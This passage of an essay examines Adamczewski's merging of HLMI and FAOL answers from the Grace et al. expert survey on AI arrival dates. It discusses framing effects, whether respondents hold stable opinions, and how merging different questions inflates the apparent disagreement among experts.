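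The merged forecast is also about a question nobody was asked, since each respondent forecast either HLMI or FAOL, while the merged result is about automating "all tasks or occupations". If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the merged curve estimates when it will happen. If respondents thought of them as different events, the curve describes an event picked by tossing a coin, which a planner can't prepare for. Adamczewski himself notes that "the median expert thinks" is a simplification, because no expert directly answered a question about 2048 or 2103.

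He replies that Grace and colleagues kept HLMI and FAOL separate but had already combined fixed-year answers with fixed-probability answers. Anyone who objects to combining different questions, he argues, should object to that too and publish four curves. This is a fair criticism of the original presentation, but it doesn't show that merging is right. An analyst could publish all four curves on one page, next to a combined one. A planner could then check whether her decision depends on the wording. If she would act on a 20% chance within 15 years of the survey, for example, she would act based on the HLMI curve but not the FAOL curve.

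### Is there a single opinion to recover?

Combining answers makes most sense if each researcher has an arrival distribution in mind and the formats only distort how they report it. Adamczewski suggests in a footnote that expert opinion may instead be "undefined or unstable". A respondent who has never thought about the date might work out one answer when asked about tasks and another when asked about occupations. She would then have no underlying opinion that correcting or averaging her answers could recover.

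Merging answers to different questions also affects how to read the range of opinion. Adamczewski considers showing that range one of his most important improvements on earlier analyses. In his merged results, the middle half of experts give automation by 2048 a probability between 1% and 60%. Part of this range comes from differences between the questions. Suppose all researchers had identical views, but the wording led everyone asked about HLMI within 20 years to say 30% and everyone asked about FAOL to say 2%. The middle half of the merged group would run from 2% to 30%, even though nobody disagreed.

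But wording can't explain all of the range. Among people who answered the same question in the same format, the middle 70% put the chance of HLMI within the next 20 years anywhere from 4% to 75%, so either researchers really disagree or many of them are guessing.

Adamczewski considers the doubt about whether respondents have stable opinions "rather philosophical". He sees the practical question as whether to combine the answers or present them separately, and he thinks combining them is necessary to produce useful results. He adds that scientists routinely combine things that are alike in some ways and different in others. A doctor can learn something from averaging blood-pressure readings taken at different times of day, even if the patient has no single true blood pressure.

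The reply justifies publishing an average, but only as a description of how researchers answer a particular mixture of questions. The average may not be a belief that any of them would recognise. Grace and colleagues go further and treat the format effects as evidence that even the group's combined answer to any one question isn't an accurate guide.

Asking the same people the same question a month later would help show how serious the problem is. If their answers changed a lot while AI changed little, most of them probably had no settled opinion. Stable answers would be harder to interpret, because the question could have led people with no settled opinion to the same answer both times.
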